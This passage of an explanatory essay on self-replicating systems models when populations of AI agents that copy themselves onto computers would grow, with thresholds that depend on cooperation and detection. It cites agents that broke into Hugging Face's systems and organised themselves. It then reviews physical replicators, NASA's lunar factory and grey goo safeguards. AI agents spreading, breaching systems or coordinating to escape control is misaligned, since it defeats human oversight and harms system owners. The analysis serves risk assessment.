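Suppose k is 1 and m is 0.2, so the break-even value of q is 0.2. If q is 0.1, the growth rate is −0.1 and the population halves in about seven intervals. If q is 0.3, the growth rate is +0.1 and the population doubles in about seven intervals. An agent with a 20% risk of loss per interval lasts five intervals on average, so it leaves an average of 0.5 new agents in the first case and 1.5 in the second. These averages are the values of R, and the population grows if R is above 1, as in a branching process.

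The size of the population does not affect whether it grows or shrinks, because ten times as many agents add ten times as many copies and lose ten times as many. If tests on a handful of these agents correctly showed that they could not sustain themselves, a million of them could not either.

### Agents that work together

In Crawley and Tanaka's second version, all N agents cooperate on one attempt, and the chance of success, p(N), rises with N. If the attempt succeeds, the population gains kN agents, so its growth rate is k × p(N) − m.

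They derive p(N) by treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. They assume that looking one step further ahead always eliminates the same fraction of the remaining failures. But each further step also multiplies the number of paths to explore, and so the work required. If the work done is proportional to the number of agents, every doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by the same factor, 2 to the power −β, where β is a number they call the collaboration gain.

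In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the break-even rate m/k is 20%, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the number of agents removes only about 2.4% of the remaining chance of failure. The chance that N agents succeed is p(N) = 1 − 0.9 × (N/16)^(−0.035). The critical population, at which p(N) reaches 0.2, is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. The table applies the formula to other sizes, again with k = 1 and m = 0.2.

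| Agents working together | Chance of success | Growth rate per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 64 | 14.3% | −5.7% |
| 256 | 18.3% | −1.7% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,024 | 22.2% | +2.2% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

A laboratory that tested these agents in groups of up to 16 would see their numbers fall and might conclude that they were safe. But a population of a thousand of the same agents would grow, and grow faster as it got larger.

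Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish on its own. In a weak Allee effect, small populations still grow, but more slowly than larger ones. In a strong one, as *Pushed beyond the brink* defines it, individuals fail to replace themselves below a critical density. Honey bees are an example. In the model in *How Hives Collapse*, a hive that is too small cannot establish itself, while a larger one grows to an upper size where deaths overtake the recruitment of new bees.

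Populations of agents would have an upper limit too. If the computers within reach could support only 300 agents, no group could reach a critical population of 463, and any group would shrink.

Crawley and Tanaka's threshold is also an average, which can mislead when all the agents depend on one joint attempt. At 463 agents, one attempt in five succeeds. With k = 1 and m = 0.2, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. After one success and four failures, 463 agents have become about 340. The average growth rate at this size is still zero, but only because a few populations have several successes in a row.

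*Pushed beyond the brink* recommends defining Allee effects by the geometric mean of growth when conditions fluctuate for the whole population at once. By that definition, the threshold in this example would be about 7,800 agents. It would be much closer to 463 if each attempt risked a smaller share of the population.

### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that each agent's risk of loss stays the same as the population grows, though Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that a larger population might be easier to detect. Easier detection could matter a great deal because the critical population is very sensitive to losses. If m were 0.25 instead of 0.2, the critical population in their example would rise from 463 to about 2,900, and if m were 0.15, it would fall to about 80. A modest improvement in finding and removing agents could therefore keep a much larger population in decline.

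A more questionable assumption is that each success adds new agents in proportion to the existing population. This is reasonable if the agents discover a password that all of them can use to get onto separate computers, but wrong if they break into a single server with room for 50 more agents, because 500 attackers would gain no more from it than five. With losses of 20% per interval and at most 50 additions, the population could never grow beyond 250. The agents could split into teams and attack several servers, but growth would then depend on what one team can do, and adding more teams would not improve each team's chances. The assumption also ignores scarcity, since the agents would presumably take over the easiest computers first.

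The model further assumes that the agents pool their work perfectly, so that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. Crawley and Tanaka tried three alternatives, keeping the other numbers the same:

- If useful work grows more slowly than the population, in proportion to N^0.72, the threshold rises to about 1,714.
- If useful work levels off because of a bottleneck, such as a shared message channel, the threshold is about 550. With a collaboration gain below about 0.026, however, no population can grow.
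- If crowding eventually reduces the total work done, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

Experiments with teams of agents give some idea of which alternative is closest. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild large computer programs from scratch within six hours. On the five hardest tasks, the rebuilt programs passed an average of 19.3% of tests with one agent and 28.8% with 128. For one of the five, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Crawley and Tanaka's curve, fitted to these end points, gives collaboration gains of about 0.026 for the five tasks and 0.056 for pandoc. Their example value of 0.035 is therefore plausible for programming, although rebuilding a program is different from acquiring computers.

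Other results are less favourable to perfect pooling. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) found that performance followed an S-shaped curve as researchers added agents, so the gains eventually levelled off. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), quality was no better with 256 self-organising agents than with 64, and about 45% of the larger group sat idle. But the tasks were easy enough that 64 agents already scored 0.96, which left little room for improvement. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that doubling a team from 10 agents to 20 cut one measure of their efficiency from 95% to 47%. The team's total output still rose by about 80%, compared with the 100% that perfect pooling would give.

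Whether extra agents help also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents in 260 configurations. The teams' performance ranged from 81% better than a single agent's on financial reasoning, which they could divide up, to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on earlier ones. This comparison is harsher on teams than Crawley and Tanaka's situation, because the teams had the same total computing budget as the single agents, whereas each new member of a spreading population would add a computer. But taking over a computer also involves steps that depend on one another, and extra agents may not help much with those.

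The largest uncertainty is where real systems stand relative to the threshold. Researchers have measured how often single AI models succeed when told to copy themselves, but applying the model requires realistic values of k and m and data on how success changes with the number of agents. Crawley and Tanaka found suitable public results on a cybersecurity benchmark only for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents. The fitted collaboration gains ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, this range would put the threshold between about 90 and about 1,800. Each fit used only three points, and the benchmark tested whether agents could exploit a known software flaw, which is only part of establishing another agent.

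Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. They propose that laboratories gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments, measure how the agents' abilities change, and re-estimate the critical population for each new generation of models.

### Cooperation without an organiser

The model gives the organisation claim some support, but only under certain conditions. If agents working alone succeed more often than m/k, their population grows without cooperation. If k is no greater than m, so that a success adds no more agents than are lost in an interval, even perfect cooperation cannot make the population grow. Cooperation decides the outcome only between these extremes, when agents working alone fail too often to sustain their population but a large enough group would succeed often enough.

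In that range, cooperation can matter as much as individual ability. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, raising the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15% would lower the critical population from 463 to about 90. Doubling the collaboration gain without changing the 16 agents' success rate would lower it to about 86. Better ways of sharing discoveries could therefore increase the danger as much as better hacking skills would.

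The equations don't require a human to arrange the cooperation. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the agents chose their own tasks without a central agent assigning them, settled overlaps by messaging each other, and in the larger groups developed specialised roles and standard procedures that nobody had given them. But people had supplied the shared workspace, the messaging system, and a prompt telling every agent to claim tasks and share its findings. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that agents can work out the details of an organisation than that they would create one from nothing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 went further by setting up their own message board.

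A critical population is also an obstacle to unplanned spread. A single agent that copied itself by accident would start far below the threshold, and its descendants would probably disappear before there were enough of them to benefit from cooperating. Something would have to bring hundreds or thousands of agents together first. People already do this for other reasons. OpenAI, for example, ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. There is no evidence that those agents were close to multiplying by themselves, but if a group of that size did start to grow, the people who launched it would have supplied the necessary numbers without intending to.

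## Physical machines that copy themselves: experiments and factory designs

A program that copies itself can use computers that already exist, but a physical machine needs a new body for every copy, so its reproduction number depends on where the parts come from. Since the 1950s, people have built a few machines that copy themselves, all of which assemble their copies from ready-made parts. Engineers have also designed factories that would make their own parts out of rock or sand, but nobody has built one.

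### Copying from ready-made parts

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose wanted to know how simple the earliest self-reproducing things on Earth might have been. As *From Idea to Reality* describes, in 1957 he made two kinds of wooden block, A and B, which could hook together as A-B or B-A. When he shook loose blocks from side to side in a channel where they could not pass one another, they collided but never linked. When he added one linked A-B pair, it turned the blocks that bumped into it to an angle where they could hook together, and more A-B pairs formed. Starting with a B-A pair instead produced only B-A pairs.

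Each pair of Penrose's wooden blocks is a replicator. It works because Penrose cut the blocks to the right shapes, confined them to a channel and shook the channel to supply energy. He also required that copies form only from an existing pair, since living things do not appear spontaneously. The blocks show how little a replicator needs to contain, but because of this requirement they provide no evidence about whether one could arise unplanned.

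Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, built a model railway in 1958 in which a pair of cars could assemble a copy of itself. The A cars carried instructions on a mechanism like a punched card, and the B cars could sense passing cars and switch the points. He parked one of each on a siding while loose cars circled the main track. The parked pair selected an A car and then a B car, and steered them onto the next siding to make a second pair.

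The pair copied the order of the cars but not the instructions, because every loose A car already had its own. Jacobson described a version that would copy the punched card too, but never built it. He remarked that his models were simple assemblies of complex parts, the reverse of living things.

Copies with only two parts leave little room for error, but longer machines need a way to deal with wrong parts. In 2005, Saul Griffith and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology addressed this with small robotic blocks that drifted on a shaking air table. Each block had hooks, sensors to identify its neighbours and a program that determined which ones to hold, according to *Machines making other machines* (2005). The blocks were yellow or green and formed strings of five, such as yellow-green-green-yellow-yellow. A block let go of any neighbour that was the wrong colour, as Live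 Science's *New 'Biological' Robots Build Themselves* explains.

This is the kind of error correction that Marletto's argument requires. The blocks can detect a mistake because there are only two possible colours. Griffith also argues in *Growing Machines* that four kinds of tile with seven states each would be enough to copy any three-dimensional structure, by copying a string of tiles and then folding it. The string would be both the description of the structure and the material for it. But each block in the experiment contained electronics and moving hooks, and no arrangement of blocks could have made another block.

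*Self-Reproducing Machines*, a 2005 paper by Victor Zykov and colleagues, describes a tower of four cubes that built a copy of itself without relying on shaking. Each cube had electromagnets on its faces and two halves that could swivel against each other. The tower bent over, picked up more cubes and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. People supplied the new cubes by placing them where the tower would reach for them.

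Frog cells can do something similar without any electronics. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) took cells from frog embryos and let them form swimming clusters, often called xenobots. Placed among loose cells, the clusters pushed them into piles, which developed into new clusters that looked and moved like the old ones. The researchers had not altered the cells' genes to make this happen, and the ability had not specifically evolved.

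Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an unplanned origin, because the ability to replicate appeared in cells that neither engineers nor natural selection had prepared for it. But the cells were already alive and could already move, stick together and use energy, and the researchers supplied the loose cells.

The lines of descent were also short. Round clusters reproduced for two generations at most, because the copies became too small to gather enough cells. An AI program found that a C-shaped parent would do better, and the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* reports that these parents had descendants as far as great-great-grandchildren. Even so, the reproduction number of these improved replicators soon fell below 1.

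The most recent machines in this line grow by taking in parts. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built them at Columbia University from motorised bars with magnets at both ends (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024). Each bar extends from 28 cm to 43 cm and by itself can only crawl back and forth. In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined together, crawled off a ledge and folded up against an obstacle into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope.

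In another experiment, a seven-bar robot helped make a new one. It stood on a raised platform, reached down through a slot and lifted a star and a triangle so they could close into a tetrahedron. Once the researchers had settled on a set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts. The new robot had only six bars and would have needed to find a seventh to match its helper.

A person at a keyboard controlled the bars in every physical experiment. Over 37 attempts at the folding step, the team kept adjusting the obstacle and the carpet while the operator learned the controls. Wyder and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes in which the bars moved at random. The flat six-bar shape appeared in 44.3% of the runs, helped by favourable starting positions, but the tetrahedron never appeared. They conclude that the bars could grow by themselves even if they moved at random. The simulations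 support this conclusion for the flat shapes, but applying it to the tetrahedron is a guess about what longer simulations would show.

Each bar needed more than $200 worth of materials, including motors, batteries and a circuit board. The robots could replace a bar whose battery had run down, but they could not recharge it or make a new one.

### How far these machines got

NASA held a summer study of self-replicating machines in 1980. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, set out its proposal for developing such a machine in four phases, which also serve as a measure of the laboratory machines:

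- In Phase A, a robot arm assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, copies its program into the new robot and switches it on. The copy then has to do the same.
- In Phase B, the robot also assembles other useful things from supplied parts.
- In Phase C, people supply only metal bars, sheets and ingots. The robot has to make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
- In Phase D, it starts from ordinary soil and ore.

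The laboratory machines all belong in Phase A or below. Columbia's robots needed an operator, and Jacobson's cars did not copy their instructions. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, gets a little way into Phase C because it can print many of its own plastic parts, but its owner has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the new printer.

The study predicted that Phase C would be much harder than the first two phases, and that Phase D would be the hardest. A robot arm that builds another arm from a kit only has to assemble parts. To make the motors too, it needs machines that wind wire and cut metal, and those machines also have motors.

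### Closure and the missing few per cent

Assembling a kit and starting from soil differ in closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a replicating system can supply itself. A system can fall short on matter, energy or information separately. The NASA team also asked whether a factory could make every kind of part it needed, whether it could make enough of them, and whether it could make them fast enough.

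A 100-tonne factory that can make 95% of its own mass still needs 5 tonnes of imports for each copy. Ten doublings would turn one factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 new factories would need 5,115 tonnes of imports, about half of it for the last doubling. If suppliers could send only 50 tonnes a year, the population would grow by at most ten factories a year, however large it already was. If each factory could make 99% of its own mass, the limit would be 50 factories a year. Growth can therefore stay exponential only if imports grow exponentially too.

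Because the machines depend on imports, whoever controls the imports has a way to stop them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends deliberately building in this kind of dependence, so that a replicator could hardly copy itself outside an artificial setting.

Engineers call the items that a self-replicating machine needs but cannot make "vitamins", by analogy with vitamin C, which people have to eat although most other vertebrates can make their own. Studies of manufacturing in space suggested that factories could reach 90 to 96% closure, meaning they could make that share of what they needed, but these factories did not have to replicate. The remaining 4 to 10% might include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

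The percentage of its own weight that a factory can make therefore overstates its self-sufficiency. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the observation that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips. Importing the chips adds little freight, whereas making them would require heavy machinery in the factory and in every copy of it.

Adding a machine to make a missing part can leave the factory with more parts to make, because the machine has parts of its own. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires r new kinds on average, each of which requires r more. If r is below 1, the complete list has 1,000/(1 − r) kinds of part, by the same arithmetic as for a branching process. That comes to 2,000 if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r stays at 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can never make all its own parts.

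One way to lower r is to use fewer types of part. *More Recent Developments* describes a proposal by Will Langford and colleagues to build replicators from just thirteen. Zuse had a similar plan for standardised parts and began work on an automatic assembly machine, the SRS72, but abandoned it in 1974. A short parts list makes assembly simpler, but the parts still have to be made. If one of the thirteen is an electronic component, making it could require many different machines.

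Georg von Tiesenhausen, a member of the NASA team, and Wesley Darbro argued in a separate 1980 report that closure must be possible in principle. All existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, and people make those parts with a finite number of kinds of machine. Human industry as a whole can make more of itself, since it built its own factories. The argument doesn't establish how small a self-sufficient collection of machines could be, and Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that nobody knows.

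Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit gives some sense of the scale a self-copying factory might need. It took in iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations, and sent out finished cars. The site covered 1,100 acres and had about 100 miles of railway. Even at that size, it could make nearly all of a car, which is much easier than making another River Rouge.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* answers the objection that human industry includes humans by arguing that an economy that produces all of its own structure is self-replicating even if people control it. This is reasonable about matter closure, but it leaves open whether machines could supply the control. The book's evidence for information closure is that computer viruses replicate without human direction. But a virus only has to copy a file, while a factory also has to schedule its furnaces, detect faults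 and prioritise repairs.

### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 study remains the most detailed attempt to design a factory that would close these gaps. In one of its two designs, a full-sized factory would build complete replicas of itself. Under one plan, each factory would build three replicas and then switch to making useful products, so three generations would give 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. The other design, which the team worked out in more detail, was a 100-tonne "seed" that would grow on the Moon and could also send out new seeds.

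The seed has eight subsystems. The masses below come from the team's estimates for a seed that could make 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year.

| Subsystem | What it does | Mass in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Helps mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, level ground and tow vehicles | 4.4 |
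| Chemical processing | Extracts useful elements from soil | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Casts and cuts parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly | Builds machines, stores parts and carries out repairs | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | Coordinates the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |
| Total | | 63–146 |

After landing, robots would put up a small solar array and level the site. Five paving robots would then spend a working year laying the floor by melting the soil with focused sunlight, while others unpacked and set up the rest of the factory. The finished seed would be a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells.

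Mining robots would then dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. The chemical plant would separate the minerals and use acid to extract the elements. Furnaces would melt metal and basalt, automatic equipment would cast them in moulds, and lasers would do the finer cutting. Robots would assemble the parts into machines and either install them at the factory's edge or use them for repairs. The waste would go back into the pit, which other robots could later pave over so the factory could expand.

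The full description of the seed would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary memory card today. Making the computer that reads the description is harder than storing it. The team provisionally allowed 3 tonnes for electronics manufacture, but the table's lower estimate for fabrication, 137 kg, clearly leaves this out.

The seed's mass and its one-year copying time were starting assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, then estimated whether such a seed could make its own mass in a year. This target fell within the range of their estimates, which they took as tentative evidence that the design was feasible. They called their figures crude, and nobody has tested whether the subsystems would work together.

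If each factory made one copy a year, there would be 512 factories in the tenth working year, together producing 51,200 tonnes a year. In Freitas and Gilbreath's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because solar-powered machines would stand idle during the lunar night. The tenth working year would therefore come about twenty years after landing.

Factories could multiply faster if they cooperated. If all N existing factories worked on the same new one, they might finish it in 1/N of a year, and it could immediately help build the next. The population would then multiply by about 2.718 each working year instead of 2, for the same reason that money grows faster when a bank adds interest continuously. By the tenth working year there would be 12,367 factories, about 24 times as many as without cooperation. This is an upper limit because it assumes that a thousand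 factories could build another in under nine hours, ignoring the time castings take to cool and parts take to travel.

### Digging for the rarest element

The NASA team also calculated how much soil a factory would have to process to get all its materials. If a kilogram of factory contains a mass O of some element, a kilogram of soil contains a mass I of it, and the chemical plant recovers a fraction E, then each kilogram of factory requires O/(E × I) kilograms of soil. The element with the highest figure sets the requirement for the whole factory, since the plant can extract the others from the same soil.

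The design uses aluminium wire because the lunar soil in the study contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper. The team assumed that the plant would recover 93% of each element, so a factory that was 1% copper would need about 750 kg of soil for each kilogram of factory. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil, so the same mass of aluminium would need only about 160 grams of soil.

The team's own design used 18 elements and needed 45 kg of soil per kilogram of factory, or 4,500 tonnes for a 100-tonne copy. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kg per kilogram, or nearly 300,000 tonnes. In both cases, 14 kg of soil or less per kilogram of factory would supply over 90% of the materials, and most of the digging would be for small amounts of rare elements.

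The team concluded that complete closure was achievable in principle, but that it might be cheaper to aim for 90 to 95% and send the rest from Earth. It also allowed for people to control the machinery remotely from Earth, or even to live in the factory and help it reproduce. NASA did not take the project forward.

### Later designs for deserts and the Moon

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", factories that would take materials from air, water and soil and energy from sunlight, beginning on seashores. He pointed out that the energy needed to build a machine rises with its mass, while the sunlight it collects rises only with its surface area, so the machines should be small or at least very thin. As an economic test, he said they should double in number faster than money does at compound interest, which takes about 14 years at 5%.

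In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt worked out a design for a system of self-replicating machines, called auxons, that would operate in deserts. Small mobile robots, 10 to 30 cm long, would run on electrified ceramic tracks between solar cells and fixed manufacturing equipment. A high-temperature process using carbon would extract ten common elements, including iron, silicon and aluminium, from desert topsoil. This avoids the need to find rare elements, but Lackner and Wendt did not fully analyse what materials the system would need, so it remains uncertain whether it could obtain everything required to copy itself.

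An auxon colony would reproduce as a whole, with no single robot copying itself. Zuse had imagined a similar self-reproducing workshop, in which different machines make one another's parts. Dividing the work this way makes each machine simpler, but the colony needs the right numbers of each kind and would stop reproducing if it lost all the machines of one essential kind.

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has worked on making the difficult parts from lunar materials. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, he argues that a self-replicating factory needs nearly 100% closure of matter, energy and information, and must make all its own tools as well as its parts. He concentrates on 3D-printed motors because every robot and machine tool in such a factory needs them. He has found many problems but no fundamental obstacle.

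Ellery has also suggested replacing microchips with vacuum tubes, the glass devices used in early computers, because they are much easier to make. But they take up far more room and material. NASA's team estimated that its seed needed about 15 billion bits of working memory, though it thought this figure was probably too high. Even if each bit needed only one tube weighing a gram, the memory alone would weigh about 15,000 tonnes. A factory controlled by tubes would therefore need much simpler electronics.

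Other proposals approach complete closure gradually. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a volunteer project that set out to update NASA's design, aiming first for 99% closure by weight and then for the remaining 1%. A 2024 conference abstract, *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, suggests launching a 10-tonne unit that would grow to 100 tonnes before it copied itself. In 2013 Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed starting with lunar equipment, controlled from Earth, that could make only some of its own parts, and then making each generation more self-sufficient than the last.

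### Factories where robots build robots

Robots already help build robots in ordinary factories. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe an early example, a factory planned by the Japanese company FANUC and announced in 1980. It would make about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year with 100 supervisors. Within five years, FANUC expected it to make $300 million worth a year with 200 people, fewer than a tenth as many as a conventional factory would need.

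On those figures, output per person would roughly double. The number of people would also double, because production was to grow faster than automation could replace them. FANUC's planned factory, described at the time as "unmanned", therefore had far fewer workers than usual rather than none. Its robots made other robots, but people supervised the work, and the factory was not meant to make everything it consumed.

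More recently, companies that make humanoid robots have planned to use them on their own production lines. In February 2025 the American company Apptronik announced that the manufacturer Jabil would build its Apollo robots and test them on tasks such as sorting parts and delivering them to the line. A month later Figure, also American, announced a factory with an initial capacity of up to 12,000 humanoids a year, where it intended to have its robots do some of the assembly and move materials.

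Under these plans, robots would take over some of the assembly work, but people would still design the robots, set up the production lines, deal with unusual breakdowns and decide how many robots to make. The factories also depend on chips and other components from elsewhere. A robot on such a line helps make more robots, but it is far from being able to reproduce without those supplies.

### What a self-sufficient machine population would need

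The NASA team's procedure for checking closure lists the jobs in a self-sufficient factory. The factory has to mine minerals, refine them into materials, make parts, and assemble the parts into larger units and those units into machines. It also needs transport, storage, inspection, repair, computers and energy. For each job, the designers ask whether the factory can do it at all, do enough of it and do it fast enough.

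A factory can copy itself only as fast as its slowest job allows. If the mines could supply enough material for 200 tonnes of parts a year but the part-making machines could produce only 50 tonnes, a 100-tonne copy would take two years. Doubling the number of mining robots would only add to the unused soil. Somebody or something therefore has to keep the different kinds of machine in proportion as their numbers grow.

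Repair reduces the growth rate further. A factory that weighs 100 tonnes and makes 100 tonnes of parts a year can grow by only 80 tonnes if 20 tonnes of its machinery wear out in that time. If all 100 tonnes wear out each year, the factory uses its entire output for replacements and never grows. It must also make its own repair equipment.

In NASA's design, a central computer would coordinate all this through a hierarchy of smaller computers. In principle, the machines could work without a central computer if each responded to local shortages, for example by making more bearings when the stock ran low. Wyder and colleagues propose something similar for future robots, with each module responding to its own sensors and its neighbours while sharing an objective with the others. But people would still have to write those rules, unless the machines could work them out themselves.

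The physical evidence therefore supports the claim about organisation better than the logic of self-reproduction does. A machine population that starts from rock needs many different abilities at once, and most of them do not help it replicate until the others are in place. A mining robot that appeared by accident would leave no offspring if nothing nearby could refine its ore.

Still, nobody would have to plan the whole population of machines in advance. In Metzger and colleagues' proposal, people fill the gaps at first and hand over one job at a time to machines. Their goal is self-sufficiency, but a company could automate the same jobs just to save money. Nobody would then need to intend the final result, although people would have organised every step.

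## Whether a physical replicator could run away by accident

NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed would be hard to overlook, but in the 1980s the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a self-replicating factory roughly the size of a bacterium. His "assemblers" would build things, including more assemblers, by putting molecules in place one at a time. Nobody has made one, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that they are chemically impossible. Still, the debate about them is the fullest discussion of whether physical replicators could multiply out of control by accident.

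Drexler started the debate in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined a replicator in a bottle of chemicals that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion of them, and they would stop only when the chemicals ran out. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, he warned that artificial "bacteria" able to live outside the bottle and digest almost anything could spread like pollen and destroy the living world within days. He was thinking of a laboratory accident, and he called the danger the grey goo problem. He meant by the name that replicators able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a weed, not that they would be grey or gooey.

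### The abilities a runaway device would need

By 2004 Drexler thought the fear of accidents was distracting people from more serious problems. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) summarises a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They argued that non-replicating machines are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things molecule by molecule. Their alternative was a desktop-sized "nanofactory", in which specialised machines stay in fixed positions and conveyors carry parts between them. It would not need to move about, live off natural materials or evolve.

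The Center lists five abilities that grey goo would have to fit into one tiny package:

- Mobility, to travel through its surroundings.
- A shell, to keep out ultraviolet light and harmful chemicals.
- Control, meaning a complete set of blueprints and a computer to interpret them.
- Metabolism, to break down whatever chemicals it meets into simple ingredients.
- Fabrication, to turn those ingredients into new machines.

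The nanofactory's tiny fabricators would do nothing if someone removed or unplugged them. The Center concludes that developing molecular manufacturing carries no risk of accidentally producing grey goo.

The list shows that a single fault could not turn a nanofactory into grey goo, but it would be too strong to say there is no risk at all. Engineers might want some of the listed abilities for other reasons. A device for cleaning up polluted soil, for example, would need to move, protect itself and break down chemicals. Its makers would still have a good reason not to let it replicate, because a device made in a factory can be simpler than one that must also copy itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* makes this point about medical devices. The argument that replicators would not run away by accident therefore depends partly on nobody finding a use for ones that live in the wild.

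On its own, the ability to replicate is also a poor guide to danger. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two nanofactories that can make the same range of products. One turns acetylene gas into tiny blocks and then into products, while the other starts from ready-made blocks. The block machine could fairly easily copy itself because it only has to stick blocks together, whereas the acetylene machine might need 100 times as much machinery to do so. But the acetylene machine would be far more useful to a hostile government. The block machine has very low closure, and its population could not grow without a supply of blocks.

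### Whether machines could evolve the missing abilities

A replicator that lacked one of the five abilities might acquire it over many generations. Drexler thinks this unlikely for machines that engineers design. In his own summary, reproduced in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, he says that something can evolve only if it can regularly tolerate small, uncoordinated changes, occasionally benefit from them, and remain competitive after each one. Organisms have to meet these conditions, but designed machines generally don't, because an engineer can change many parts at once and pass through intermediate designs that work only on paper.

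A machine might work better with half-inch pipes than with quarter-inch ones, but its fittings, valves and supports would have to change too. If ten parts had to change in the same copy, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of changing in the right way, the chance of all ten doing so would be one in 10⁶⁰. Any population that could fit on Earth would be unlikely to produce such a copy.

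The Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution*, a reply to Drexler, points out that evolution acts on a machine's description and not directly on its body. In its example, a highly compressed description might use a single number to set the size of every pipe and fitting, so one random change would alter them all together. Machines with rigid bodies can therefore still evolve if their descriptions allow it.

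Designers can make a replicator less likely to evolve by choosing how to describe it. Von Neumann preferred a tape that listed the steps for building a machine to a blueprint of its parts and how they fit together. Changing an early step can have large effects and changing a late one small effects, which gives natural selection a wider range of variation to act on. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* therefore suggests using a blueprint if the aim is to prevent evolution.

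A more awkward objection is that machines might inherit changes that are not in the description, something von Neumann's design normally prevents. Phoenix points out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a badly made robot arm might tend to make other arms with the same fault. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. Checking the description would not reveal such a fault. The fault would probably carry too little information to give a machine something as complicated as a digestive system, but it might disable a safeguard.

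Drexler concluded that building a replicator capable of evolution would be a separate and difficult goal. That makes grey goo an unlikely by-product of manufacturing, but some people want machines to evolve. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) thought that devices able to consume the biosphere were very unlikely to arise purely by accident, but that they might come from deliberate attempts to create artificial life, perhaps using programs that vary designs and keep the best. The experimenters would then have intended the machines to evolve without intending the result. Freitas proposed an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate by themselves, but not on simulating them.

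### Replicators that cannot live in the wild

The Foresight Guidelines, which nanotechnology researchers drafted in 1999 and 2000, turn these arguments into rules for designers. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports, the first principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines suggest several ways to prevent this, such as making a device depend on a fuel or part that does not exist in nature, broadcasting instructions to it by radio or other means, and programming it to stop working on a set date.

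Another recommended safeguard is to encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. This blocks evolution because a small change to the encrypted version no longer produces a small change in the machine. A checksum, a short number calculated from the blueprint, has a similar effect. The machine compares it with a stored value and stops building if the two differ. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random change in 4.3 billion.

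Encryption and checksums stop a replicator from changing, but they would not stop one that already had all five abilities from spreading. Dependence on outside supplies or instructions is a stronger safeguard because it keeps the reproduction number at zero in the wild, as long as the device cannot find a substitute.

A replicator that depends on outside supplies can still multiply quickly. In a proposed technique called exponential assembly, tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling their number each time until they cover both surfaces. Lithography, the printing method chipmakers use, supplies the parts, and power and control signals come from outside. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls the system "inherently safe" because the arms could do nothing without these supplies.

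### What if someone leaves the safeguards out?

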